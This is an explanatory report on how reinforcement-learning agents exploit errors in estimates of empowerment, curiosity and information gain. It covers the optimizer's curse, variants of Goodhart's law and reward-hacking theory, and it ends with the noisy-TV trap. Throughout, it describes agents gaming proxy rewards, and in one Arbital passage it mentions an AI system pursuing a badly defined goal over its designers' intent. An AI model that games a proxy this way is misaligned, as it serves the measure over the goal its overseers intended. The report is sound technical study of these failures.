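# How agents exploit errors in estimates of empowerment, curiosity and information gain

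## What are empowerment, curiosity and information gain, and why must they be estimated?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. A person usually designs that reward for a task, such as winning a game. Empowerment, curiosity and information gain are rewards that instead depend only on the agent's own experience and its influence over its surroundings. Empowerment measures how much control the agent has over what it will observe later. Information gain measures how much an observation teaches the agent about its environment. Curiosity, in its most common form, measures how wrong the agent's predictions were. Nobody can compute empowerment or information gain exactly outside small simulated worlds, so the agent maximises an estimate and may settle on behaviour for which that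 estimate is too high.

### Policies and intrinsic rewards

A state $s$ is everything about the agent and its environment that affects what happens next. For a robot on a tiled floor, it might be just the tile the robot stands on. The agent picks an action $a$, such as a step north, and the environment moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$. These transition probabilities are the environment's dynamics. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and the agent learns by adjusting its policy to collect more reward over time. Many agents see only part of the state and must rely on observations, such as camera images.

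An extrinsic reward is one designed for a task. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022) notes that learning from extrinsic reward alone mostly fails when rewards are sparse, because the agent has nothing to learn from until it finds one. In *VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016), for example, a simulated car earned one point for escaping a valley and nothing before that. Agents that explored by adding random noise to the controls almost never escaped.

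An intrinsic reward fills the gap because the agent can compute it at every step from what it has observed, done and predicted. Aubret and colleagues describe the total reward as usually a weighted sum of intrinsic and extrinsic rewards, $r = \alpha\, r_{\text{int}} + \beta\, r_{\text{ext}}$, in which either weight may be zero. When $\beta = 0$, the agent has no external task, and only the intrinsic reward, including any errors in it, shapes the policy.

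### Entropy, KL divergence and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty about an outcome before anyone has seen it:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x) \log p(x).$$

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2 and in nats when it is natural. One nat is about 1.44 bits. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, ten equally likely outcomes have about 3.32 bits, and a certain outcome has 0 bits.

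The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The divergence is zero when $P$ and $Q$ agree and positive otherwise. It also depends on their order. If $P$ describes a coin that always lands heads and $Q$ a fair coin, the divergence is 1 bit, but swapping them makes it infinite because the always-heads distribution gives tails zero probability.

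Mutual information is the average amount by which seeing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, $I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$. Suppose a person tosses a coin to choose between two switches, and each switch lights its own lamp. The lamps reveal which switch was pressed, so they carry 1 bit about the choice. If the lamps flicker at random whatever the person does, they carry 0 bits. They also carry 0 bits if the person always presses the left switch, because there is no uncertainty to remove. Mutual information depends on both the wiring and how often the person presses each switch. Its maximum over all ways of choosing the input, called the channel capacity, depends only on the wiring.

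### Empowerment as a channel capacity

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, treated an agent's actions as a message and its later sensor reading as the message received. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n;\, S_{t+n} \mid s).$$

Here $A^n$ is a sequence of $n$ actions fixed in advance, and $S_{t+n}$ is what the agent senses $n$ steps later. An agent with a hundred available actions has zero empowerment if they all lead to the same sensor reading.

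Suppose an agent on a grid can move north, south, east or west, and each action moves it one cell unless a wall blocks it. Every action has exactly one outcome, so $H(S' \mid A, s) = 0$ and the mutual information reduces to the entropy of the next state. That entropy is largest when all reachable cells are equally likely, so empowerment in a deterministic world is the logarithm of the number of distinct states the agent can reach. The survey *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) derives this result. From an open cell, the four actions lead to 4 distinct cells, so empowerment is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. In a pit that no action can leave, only one state is reachable, so empowerment is $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits.

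An agent at the end of a corridor still has 1 bit of one-step empowerment, because one action leads out and the other three leave it where it was, which makes two possible outcomes. In the maze that Klyubin and colleagues mapped, where the agent could also choose to stand still, one-step empowerment ranged from 1 bit to $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits. They also imagine a predator in the maze. After it has eaten the agent, all actions have the same effect, so empowerment is zero.

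Noise lowers empowerment. Suppose the floor is slippery, so that each action moves the agent in the intended direction with probability 0.7 and in each of the other three with probability 0.1. The agent can still reach all four neighbouring cells, but empowerment falls from 2 bits to about 0.64. If every action moves the agent to any of the four cells with equal probability, the next state has its maximum entropy of 2 bits, but empowerment is 0 because the agent's choice of action has no effect on where it lands.

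The maximum in the definition matters because the mutual information between action and next cell depends on how the agent chooses its actions. At the end of the corridor, an agent that picks its four actions equally often stays put three times in four, and the mutual information is only 0.81 bits. If the agent leaves half the time, the mutual information rises to the full 1 bit. If it always walks into the same wall, the mutual information is 0. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) calls the mutual information under the agent's actual policy "on-policy empowerment", which can never exceed the capacity.

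Empowerment describes what the agent could do from a state, whether or not it ever does it. The action distribution that attains the maximum is used to score the state. An empowerment-seeking agent follows a separate policy to reach states with high scores.

An agent's empowerment depends on its sensors as well as on the world. Klyubin and colleagues put a box on an open grid where the agent could reach 61 cells in five steps, which gives an empowerment of 5.93 bits. When the agent could both push and see the box, empowerment rose to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, because different routes to the same cell left the box in different places. When it could push the box but not see it, empowerment was 5.93 bits at every cell. Their companion paper, *Empowerment* (2005), gives the example of a neurosurgeon who notices that a patient can make a particular neuron fire. If the patient never perceives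 the result, that control does not count toward the patient's empowerment.

### Information gain and its cheap stand-in

An agent can have plenty of control over a world it already knows perfectly. Information gain rewards something else, the change in the agent's beliefs. Let $\theta$ stand for one possible account of how the environment works, and let $p(\theta \mid \xi)$ be the agent's belief in it given the history $\xi$ of all it has seen and done. After taking action $a$ and observing $s'$, the agent updates the belief by Bayes' rule. The expected information gain of the action is

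$$I(S'; \Theta \mid \xi, a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[ D_{\text{KL}}\big( p(\theta \mid \xi, a, s') \,\|\, p(\theta \mid \xi) \big) \Big],$$

the KL divergence from the old belief to the new one, averaged over the next states that might occur. *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (2020) traces the idea to a paper by Lindley of 1956. Houthooft and colleagues brought it to agents with neural networks and continuous movements.

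Suppose an agent thinks a door is equally likely to always open when pushed or never open. The first push shows which is true, an information gain of 1 bit, so a second push adds nothing. Now suppose the agent thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed. Heads would shift its belief only a little, for a gain of 0.08 bits, while tails would prove the coin fair, for a gain of 1 bit. The agent expects heads three times in four, so the expected gain from one toss is about 0.31 bits. If it already knows the coin is fair, the gain is 0 no matter how many times it tosses the coin.

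Prediction-error curiosity requires only one model, $f(s,a)$, which the agent trains to predict the next state. The reward is the distance between the actual next state $s'$ and the prediction, $\| s' - f(s,a) \|$. A poor prediction is meant to show that the agent does not yet know that part of the world. Houthooft and colleagues used a reward of this kind as a baseline for their own method.

How good a stand-in it is depends on where the errors come from. Belikov splits the uncertainty of a prediction into two parts. He writes the identity for a hidden state of the world, and it holds in the same form for beliefs about the dynamics:

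$$H(S' \mid \xi, a) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H(S' \mid a, \theta)\big] + I(S'; \Theta \mid \xi, a).$$

The expectation over $\theta$ is aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness that would remain even if the agent knew the rules. The mutual information is epistemic uncertainty, which data can remove, and it equals the expected information gain. The untried door and the fair coin both have a prediction entropy of 1 bit, which is entirely epistemic for the door and entirely aleatoric for the coin. A reward for prediction error does not distinguish between them on a first encounter, and the agent keeps receiving it for the coin after the door no longer yields any. Researchers usually call a source of endless unpredictable observations a noisy TV.

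A reward for learning progress depends on how much the prediction error falls after the model is updated, not on the size of the error. This makes it closer to information gain, but it requires comparing an old model with a new one at each step.

### Why the exact values are out of reach

The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm is a standard way to find the maximum in the definition of empowerment when the world is noisy but small. It starts with all actions equally likely. For each action, it computes the KL divergence between that action's outcomes and the average outcome over all actions. It then multiplies the action's probability by the exponential of that divergence (in nats), rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one, and repeats. Actions with distinctive outcomes become more likely. At the end of the corridor, each of the four actions starts with probability 0.25. The algorithm multiplies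 the probability of the action that leads out by 4 and the probabilities of the other three by 4/3, so after one round of rescaling the agent leaves with probability one half, which is the optimum.

The problem is concave, so any local maximum the algorithm finds is also the global one, but the algorithm becomes impractical as the number of action sequences grows. With five actions there are 3,125 sequences of length five and nearly ten million of length ten, and the algorithm needs the distribution of outcomes for every one of them. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026), which computes empowerment with this exact method, notes that this growth limits the horizon in practice. In that paper, each state is also a separate optimisation problem, so solving one does not reduce the work for its neighbours.

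The average over next states is hard to compute even when the horizon is one step. The mutual information is the expected value of $\log \frac{p(s' \mid s, a)}{p(s' \mid s)}$. An agent can sample next states by acting, but it also needs the probability of each sampled state, both given the action and averaged over all actions. The agent does not know the dynamics, and it may never be in exactly the same state twice. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, observed that the information-theoretic rewards of the time needed either the true transition probabilities or a sum over every configuration of the state space, and such a sum is infeasible when states are images. Houthooft and colleagues calculate that even a simulated walker with 26 state and action dimensions, each divided into ten coarse bins, would need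 a table of $10^{26}$ entries.

Information gain has its main difficulty in the belief itself. If the agent samples $s'$ by acting and could compute the KL divergence for that one outcome, the rewards would average out correctly over many steps. But Bayes' rule divides by $p(s' \mid \xi, a)$, the probability of the observation averaged over every possible environment:

$$p(s' \mid \xi, a) = \int p(s' \mid \xi, a; \theta)\, p(\theta \mid \xi)\, d\theta.$$

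For the door, this is a sum of two terms. When the model of the environment is a neural network, $\theta$ contains all the network's weights, and the integral runs over every possible setting of them. Nobody can evaluate that integral, so the exact posterior belief is unknown too.

### What agents compute instead

Counting is the most direct replacement. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) describes how to estimate the transition probability by dividing the number of times that action $a$ in state $s$ led to state $s_*$ by the number of times the agent took $a$ in $s$, and then compute the mutual information from these estimates. Visit counts can also serve as a reward on their own, with a bonus for states the agent has seldom seen.

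Variational methods train a network to approximate a distribution that nobody can compute. Mohamed and Rezende train one to guess which actions the agent took from the states before and after. The more accurate the guesses, the more the actions must have affected the later state, and the result is a lower bound on the mutual information. Houthooft and colleagues use a variational method differently. They replace the true belief over network weights with a simple bell-shaped distribution, $q(\theta; \phi)$, and reward the agent for the KL divergence between this approximation after an update and before it. Their method trains $q$ with a lower bound on the probability of the data, which doesn't keep the reward below the true information gain.

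An ensemble is a set of predictors trained on the same experience, and their disagreement about the next state is used to measure the agent's ignorance. Aubret and colleagues discuss ensembles as a way to estimate information gain, but still consider it hard to estimate efficiently. In random-network novelty, the agent predicts the output of a network with fixed random weights and is rewarded for its errors, which tend to be large in states it has rarely visited. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, 2022) counts this among the prediction-error methods. A learned world model predicts the next state from the current state and action. It can replace the unknown dynamics in any of the formulas above, or generate simulated experience for the agent to practise on.

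Many methods also drop the maximum over action distributions. Three of the four baseline estimators in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) measure the mutual information between actions and future states under the policy that produced the recorded data. In a state where that policy always took the same action, an accurate estimate of this mutual information is zero, even if the agent has a lot of control there.

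Any talk of error therefore has to name its target first. Write $J(s)$ for the true objective at a state, be it the capacity, the on-policy mutual information or the expected information gain, and $\hat{J}(s)$ for the number the agent computes. Then

$$\hat{J}(s) = J(s) + \varepsilon(s),$$

where $\varepsilon(s)$ is the estimator error, positive when the estimate is too high. For a whole policy the same equation holds with averages over the states that the policy visits, $\hat{J}(\pi) = J(\pi) + \varepsilon(\pi)$. Salge and colleagues draw the same line for empowerment: what an agent works out from its own world model is an approximation of its empowerment, and a poor model can skew it. For prediction-error curiosity $J$ is the information gain, and the aleatoric part of the prediction error goes into $\varepsilon$.

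The error varies from one state to another. In the grid cell where every action throws the agent into a random neighbouring cell, $J = 0$. Suppose the agent tries each of its four actions once and applies the counting recipe, choosing the action distribution that maximises the result. Since it has seen only one outcome per action, the estimated world looks deterministic, and $\hat{J}$ is the logarithm of the number of different cells it landed in. This gives the correct value of 0 only if all four throws land in the same cell, which happens once in 64 times. On average $\hat{J}$ is 1.41 bits, all of it error. At the end of a corridor with reliable actions, the same four trials give exactly 1 bit, which is correct, so on average the estimator gives a higher value to the cell where the agent has no control than to the one where it has some.

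More visits would correct this particular error, because with enough throws the counts for the four actions even out and $\hat{J}$ falls towards 0. An agent that works from a fixed set of recordings gets no more throws, so its error at that cell persists.

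## When does maximising an estimate select its errors?

Suppose an agent has an estimate $\hat{J}(s)$ for each of many states and goes to the state with the highest one. Even if every estimate is right on average, the highest is usually too high, because a state is more likely to come out on top when its value is overestimated. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect for decision analysts, who estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate.

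### The optimizer's curse

In Smith and Winkler's basic example, all $N$ options have the same true value, and each estimate is unbiased, with an independent Gaussian error of mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The highest estimate is still too high by an average of 0.56$\sigma$ with two options, 0.85$\sigma$ with three and 1.54$\sigma$ with ten.

For 100 options, the largest error averages 2.51$\sigma$, which is half the average gap between the highest and lowest of 100 normal draws given in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026). For 1,000 options it averages 3.24$\sigma$, according to a formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*. This average grows slowly with the number of options, $N$. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives an upper limit of $\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln N}$, and the average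 for a million options is only about 4.9$\sigma$.

On Klyubin and colleagues' open grid, each cell has a true five-step empowerment of 5.93 bits. If an agent estimated this value for 1,000 cells with independent errors of 0.5 bits, its highest estimate would average about 7.55 bits, close to the 7.79 bits that a visible, movable box actually provided.

The effect does not depend on the bell curve, or even on independence. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let $i^*$ be the option with the highest estimate and $i'$ the one with the highest true value. Then

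$$\hat{J}(i^*) - J(i^*) \;\geq\; \hat{J}(i^*) - J(i') \;\geq\; \hat{J}(i') - J(i').$$

The left inequality holds because $i'$ has the highest true value, and the right one because $i^*$ has the highest estimate. The last expression is the error of a fixed option, which averages zero, so the error of $i^*$ must average zero or more.

The overestimate is largest when all the options are equally good, but then the agent loses nothing by its choice. Smith and Winkler tried three options with true values of $-\Delta$, 0 and $\Delta$. Their first simulation was faulty, and they corrected it in 2007. The overestimate falls more slowly as $\Delta$ grows than they had first reported. It is 0.54$\sigma$ when $\Delta = \sigma$ and 0.21$\sigma$ when $\Delta = 2\sigma$. At $\Delta = \sigma$, the agent picks the best option 73% of the time. A wrong choice loses $\sigma$ or 2$\sigma$, so the average loss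 is between 0.27$\sigma$ and 0.54$\sigma$.

Losses can be much larger when some estimates are noisier than others. *Goodhart's Curse*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, gives an example with five actions worth \$10 each, estimated with errors of about \$2, and five that each lose \$20, estimated with errors of about \$100. All ten estimates are unbiased, but one of the bad actions has the highest estimate about nine times in ten.

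### Correlated errors and shrinkage

Picking the option with the highest estimate causes less overestimation when the options share errors. Smith and Winkler consider two equally good options, each with an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high three times in four, and the higher estimate is too high on average by half the fixed amount. If the errors are always the same, the chosen estimate is too high as often as it is too low, so its average error is zero.

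If the errors are Gaussian and every pair of options has the same positive correlation $\rho$, each error is the sum of a shared part with variance $\rho\sigma^2$ and an independent part with variance $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$. The shared part shifts all the estimates equally, so it doesn't affect which option is chosen. Only the independent part contributes to the curse, which is therefore multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. With a correlation of 0.75, the average overestimate for the state chosen from 100 halves, from 2.51$\sigma$ to 1.25$\sigma$.

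A neural network uses the same weights for every state, so its errors at similar states tend to be alike. There are therefore fewer independent chances of an overestimate, but when the network does overestimate a state, it probably overestimates the neighbouring states too.

Shrinkage is the remedy that Smith and Winkler propose. The agent starts with a prior belief about how good states usually are and pulls each estimate towards it, more strongly when the estimate is noisier. If the true values have mean $m$ and variance $\tau^2$, and both they and the errors are Gaussian, the corrected estimate is

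$$\mathbb{E}[J \mid \hat{J}] = m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\,(\hat{J} - m).$$

If the prior in Arbital's example has mean 0 and standard deviation \$20, an estimate of \$150 for one of the noisy actions shrinks to about \$5.80, while an estimate of \$12 for one of the reliable actions shrinks only to about \$11.90. The agent now chooses the reliable action. If all the estimates were equally noisy, shrinkage would not change their order, so the agent would make the same choice but expect less from it.

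With the right prior and the right noise levels, the overestimate disappears on average. Ben-Haim asks where an analyst would get these distributions, and Arbital's article adds that a wide enough search will find whatever mistakes they contain. An agent that seeks information gain also can't simply distrust its estimates for unfamiliar states, because those are often the states where it has the most to learn.

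### Errors that are high throughout a region

Some estimates are biased before the agent compares them with others. In the grid cell where every action has a random result, the counting estimate averaged 1.41 bits too high after one trial of each action, and repeating the whole experiment many times would give the same average.

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tracks its target less well once it is optimised. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this happens. Two need only selection on the measure, which can favour either noise or states where the measure no longer works. The other two involve interventions that change cause and effect, or agents with competing goals.

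Regressional Goodhart is the selection of noise that occurs when the measure equals the goal plus a random error. A state with a very high score then probably has both a high true value and a positive error. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable for any inexact measure, but its effect on the outcome can be mild. By the shrinkage formula, if true values and errors have equal variance, a state's true value exceeds the mean by, on average, half as much as its estimate does. The agent gets less than it expects, but a higher estimate still means a higher expected true value. Arbital's article credits Garrabrant with observing that picking the highest score remains the best strategy in a Gaussian case like this.

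Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation takes the agent to places where the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds. One cause is a model that is too simple. Suppose the information an agent gains per step at distance $x$ from its starting point is

$$J(x) = x - \frac{x^2}{10}, \qquad 0 \leq x \leq 10.$$

The agent has only explored up to $x = 1$, where the curve is almost straight, and it uses the estimate $\hat{J}(x) = x$. In the explored region, the estimate's error is never more than 0.1. To maximise the estimate, the agent walks to $x = 10$, where it expects a gain of 10 and gets 0. On the way it passes $x = 5$, where the true gain peaks at 2.5. The error comes from the straight-line model, not from chance, so averaging more measurements from the explored region would not change where the agent goes if it kept that model.

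The other cause is a change of regime. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it can handle. Suppose a curiosity agent is rewarded for prediction error in a building where every machine follows a fixed rule. Large errors there show that the agent has something to learn. If it goes outside and watches falling leaves, much of the error comes from details it cannot predict, so the reward no longer measures information gain.

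### What an agent's own visits correct

Unlike a person making a single choice in decision analysis, a learning agent chooses repeatedly, and each choice affects the data behind its later estimates. When it visits an overestimated state, it collects data that can lower the estimate. Suppose ten states are equally good and the highest estimate starts 1.54$\sigma$ too high. If the agent averages the original measurement of that state with nine new ones, the expected error falls to 0.15$\sigma$. The agent then moves to whichever state now has the highest estimate and corrects that estimate too.

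An underestimate, by contrast, keeps the agent from collecting the data that would correct it. The lowest of the ten estimates starts 1.54$\sigma$ too low, and the error persists because an agent that always goes to the state with the highest estimate never visits the one with the lowest. If that neglected state were the best of the ten, the agent would miss it, but none of the rewards it received would look too high.

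More data does not correct every overestimate. Let $J_\infty(s)$ be the value to which the estimate at a state would converge with unlimited data from that state. The error then has two parts:

$$\varepsilon(s) = \big(\hat{J}(s) - J_\infty(s)\big) + \big(J_\infty(s) - J(s)\big).$$

Visits reduce only the first part. In the random cell, $J_\infty = J = 0$, and the average error falls to about 0.02 bits after a hundred trials of each action. For a known fair coin with prediction uncertainty as the reward, $J_\infty$ is 1 bit and $J$ is 0, so the 1-bit error never shrinks. Arbital's article makes a similar distinction for an AI system with a badly defined goal. Experience brings the system's estimate closer to the formal goal but doesn't narrow the gap between that goal and what the designers wanted.

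Correcting an estimate in one state can also change the estimates in others. At $x = 10$, the agent in the distance example finds that there is nothing to learn. If its model must be a straight line through the starting point, and it refits that line to the new data alone, its estimate becomes 0 everywhere. This corrects the overestimate at $x = 10$ but creates an underestimate at $x = 5$.

### Four conditions for harmful exploitation

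Exploiting estimator error does lasting harm when four conditions hold together. This report introduces the list to compare cases, and no published theorem states it.

1. The error differs between states. If it were the same everywhere, it would not affect their ranking, although a constant bonus per step can still make an agent drag out a task that it could end.
2. The policy can reach the overestimated states. A large error behind a locked door has no effect on an agent that cannot open the door.
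3. The error persists on the data that the agent's own policy collects.
4. The true objective stagnates or falls while the estimate rises.

The random cell meets the first two conditions whenever the agent can walk there. An agent that keeps testing its actions soon leaves, but one that works from fixed recordings keeps choosing the cell even though it has no control there. Some errors fade fast enough that the total false reward is bounded, so they delay the agent but don't trap it permanently.

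An error can persist without doing harm, because the state with the persistent bonus can also be the best state available, and then the agent is right to stay there. A high estimate is therefore weak evidence of harm, and so is a large gap between the estimate and the true objective. A researcher has to measure the true objective during training, or at least a better approximation of it, to see whether it has stopped rising.

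### Reward hacking and open policy sets

The fourth condition depends on how the estimate and the true objective rank whole policies. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, studied when a proxy, a reward that stands in for the true one, can rank two policies wrongly. In the notation used here, the proxy and the true reward are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

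$$J(\pi) < J(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad \hat{J}(\pi) > \hat{J}(\pi').$$

An agent that switches from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ then gains estimated reward and loses true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the two rewards are unhackable.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner values those two rooms twice as much, so the pair of rewards is hackable. The pair is unhackable if the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, because cleaning one room then never scores more than cleaning two.

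The second proxy is safe only while the robot must either clean a room or leave it alone. If the robot can also choose at random, the proxy can rank a worse policy higher. For example, a robot that cleans only the attic, with probability 0.6, earns 0.6 points on average on both measures. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic with probability 0.5 averages only 0.5 points from the proxy but 1.5 from the true reward.

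Skalse and colleagues prove a theorem about any set of policies that contains an open set, roughly some policy together with every sufficiently small change to its action probabilities. Two rewards can be unhackable on such a set only if they put all the policies in the same order, or if one of them gives every policy the same value.

The reason is that the return of a policy is a weighted sum,

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F^\pi(s,a),$$

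where $R(s,a)$ is the reward for an action in a state and $F^\pi(s,a)$ counts how often the policy takes that action there, with later visits counting for less. A different reward changes the weights. Unless the two sets of weights lead to the same ranking, some small shift in the visit counts raises one sum and lowers the other. An open set always has room for that shift.

It doesn't help to consider only policies that score close to the proxy's maximum, or only policies that are nearly deterministic, because both sets still contain open sets. For a finite set of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues show that any true reward has an unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently without giving them all the same value. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from that result, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line, and extends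 the theory to errors in a model of the environment's transitions. The existence of a safe proxy on a finite set is not evidence that a particular estimator is safe.

The theorem assumes that both rewards are fixed functions of state and action. In an unchanging world, the empowerment of a state meets this assumption, and an estimate of it does too once the agent stops updating the estimate. The theorem does not directly cover information gain, which falls as the agent learns, so that the reward for the same action in the same state depends on the agent's history.

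Nor does the theorem give the size of the loss. It guarantees that a wrongly ranked pair exists, but the two policies may be almost equally good, and training may never move from one to the other. Skalse and colleagues themselves write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". A simple calculation shows how mild it can be. If the error $|\varepsilon(\pi)|$ is at most $\delta$ for every policy, the policy $\hat{\pi}$ with the highest estimate and the truly best policy $\pi^*$ satisfy

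$$J(\hat{\pi}) \;\geq\; \hat{J}(\hat{\pi}) - \delta \;\geq\; \hat{J}(\pi^*) - \delta \;\geq\; J(\pi^*) - 2\delta.$$

The agent loses at most $2\delta$, even if the rewards are hackable. The bound is useful only if $\delta$ is small for every policy the agent could adopt, including those that take it far from its data.

### How often the true reward falls

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often optimising a proxy eventually lowers the true reward. They trained policies on a proxy with increasing optimisation pressure $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0$ the policy acts at random, and at $\lambda = 1$ it is optimal for the proxy. They rescaled the returns so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1, and defined the normalised drop height as

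$$\text{NDH} = \max_{\lambda \in [0,1]} J(\pi_\lambda) - J(\pi_1).$$

If the true reward peaks at 0.8 and ends at 0.5, the drop height is 0.3. A true reward that never falls has a drop height of zero.

The test environments were small: grids, cliffs with a risk of slipping, branching trees, and random environments with up to 512 states. For each environment, Karwowski and colleagues drew a true reward and a second reward at random, then made ten proxies by blending the two in different proportions. The true reward dropped in 19.3% of the 30,400 data points.

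Their explanation is geometric. The visit counts of all possible policies fill a many-sided solid, and each reward corresponds to a direction in it. Training on the proxy moves the policy in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees, this also raises the true reward until the policy reaches a face of the solid. The policy can then only move along the face in a direction that still raises the proxy, which may lower the true reward. As optimisation continues, the policy reaches more faces, and each time it changes direction, the true reward may start to fall.

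This also gives a rule for stopping training early. Suppose a researcher knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most $\theta$. A training step at an angle $\varphi$ from the proxy cannot lower any reward within $\theta$ of the proxy as long as $\varphi + \theta$ is at most 90 degrees, or equivalently $\cos\varphi \geq \sin\theta$. The proxy reward gained per unit of movement through the solid is proportional to $\cos\varphi$, so the researcher can check this condition without knowing the true reward. Training stops when the rate of gain falls below $\sin\theta$ times its maximum, which is half the maximum when $\theta = 30$ degrees.

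The rule prevented every drop in the experiments, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. This is because it stops as soon as any reward within the range could fall, even if the true reward is still rising. If the real angle is larger than $\theta$, the rule may not prevent the drop.

The 19.3% is a frequency for randomly drawn rewards in small worlds. Tiny drops and collapses count equally towards it, and it sets no minimum for the loss in any other setting. Karwowski and colleagues prove an upper limit on how far a policy trained on the proxy can fall short of the best true reward, but an upper limit does not show that the loss will be large. Their measure can also miss harm. If an agent's true information gain levels off at 0.2, far below the best possible score, while its estimate keeps climbing, the drop height is zero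 even though the agent has stopped making progress.

Unlike the random errors in these experiments, errors in estimates of empowerment and curiosity come from the estimator's formula, model and data, so they may be concentrated in the states that the agent can reach most easily, or in states that it never visits. To apply the stopping rule, a researcher would also need a proxy that stays fixed while the agent learns, and a bound on the angle between that proxy and a true objective that nobody can compute outside small worlds.

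## Why does a noisy television hold a curious agent?

In the noisy-TV problem, an agent rewarded for prediction error can keep earning reward from a television that shows static long after the rest of the building has become predictable. The agent corrects many other overestimates by visiting the states involved, but this one persists however often the agent watches the television.

### The error that training cannot remove

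Let $m(s,a)$ be the average of all the observations that could follow action $a$ in state $s$, weighted by their probabilities. The difference between the actual observation $S'$ and the model's prediction $f(s,a)$ has two parts:

$$S' - f(s,a) = \big(S' - m(s,a)\big) + \big(m(s,a) - f(s,a)\big).$$

Squaring both sides and averaging over the possible next observations gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|S' - f(s,a)\|^2 = \|m(s,a) - f(s,a)\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\|S' - m(s,a)\|^2.$$

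The cross term is zero because $S' - m$ averages zero and the prediction is made before $S'$ is observed. The first term on the right is the model's own error, which shrinks as $f$ approaches $m$. The second is the variance of the next observation, which training cannot reduce because it does not depend on $f$. Even with a perfect model, the agent would still receive this variance as a reward.

If each of a screen's 100 pixels turns black (0) or white (1) with equal probability at every step, the best prediction for each pixel is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 whichever colour comes up. The squared error is then 0.25 per pixel and 25 for the screen. A model that starts by predicting 0 everywhere has an expected error of 50, and training brings this down to 25 but no further.

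Now suppose the building also has a room with fixed rules, where the first visit gives a reward of 40 and each visit removes 10% of the remaining error. The next four visits give 36, 32.4, 29.2 and 26.2. A sixth would give 23.6, which is less than the screen gives. An agent that always goes where the reward is highest visits the room five times and then watches the screen forever, with 59% of the room's error remaining. With ten such rooms, it would make fifty visits before settling at the screen, and 59% of the error would remain in each room. Planning ahead doesn't help, because the room's rewards can never total more than 400, and the screen gives that much in 16 visits.

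The strength of the attraction depends on the agent's sensors as well as on the randomness. If a single hidden coin turned all 100 pixels black or white together, the screen would still give a curiosity reward of 25 per visit, although the coin has only 1 bit of entropy and the static has 100. A little randomness can therefore attract the agent strongly if it changes most of the picture.

Some agents earn the negative logarithm of the probability that their model gave to the observation, instead of a squared error. The expected reward is then

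$$H(S' \mid s,a) + D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid s,a) \,\|\, p_f(\cdot \mid s,a)\big),$$

where $p_f$ is the model's distribution. Training can remove only the divergence. As Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2023) point out in *Curiosity in Hindsight*, even infinite experience leaves the agent with a reward equal to the entropy. That would be 1 bit per visit for the coin and 100 bits for the static.

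In practice, training may not remove all of the model's own error either. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) divides the total error into noise, bias and variance. Variance, as the paper uses the term, is the error from having seen too little data, and it is the only part a curious agent should pursue. Bias is the error from a model that cannot represent the right answer. If a fixed but complicated formula generated the pictures on the screen, they would not be random, but a network that could not learn the formula would keep making errors, and the agent would keep being rewarded for watching.

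### From 1991 to a maze with a television

Mavor-Parker and colleagues trace prediction-error curiosity to a 1991 paper by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. The problem with random environments soon became clear, and in another paper that year he proposed rewarding the agent when its errors fall over time, an early form of learning progress. But prediction error was easier to compute, and it became popular again in 2017 with a method described below.

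*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) trained agents on prediction error alone in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. The agents often learned to play well without receiving the game's score as a reward. They outscored a random player in 70% or 75% of the Atari games, depending on how they encoded the images. The researchers did not see the noisy-TV problem in these games, so they built an environment to produce it.

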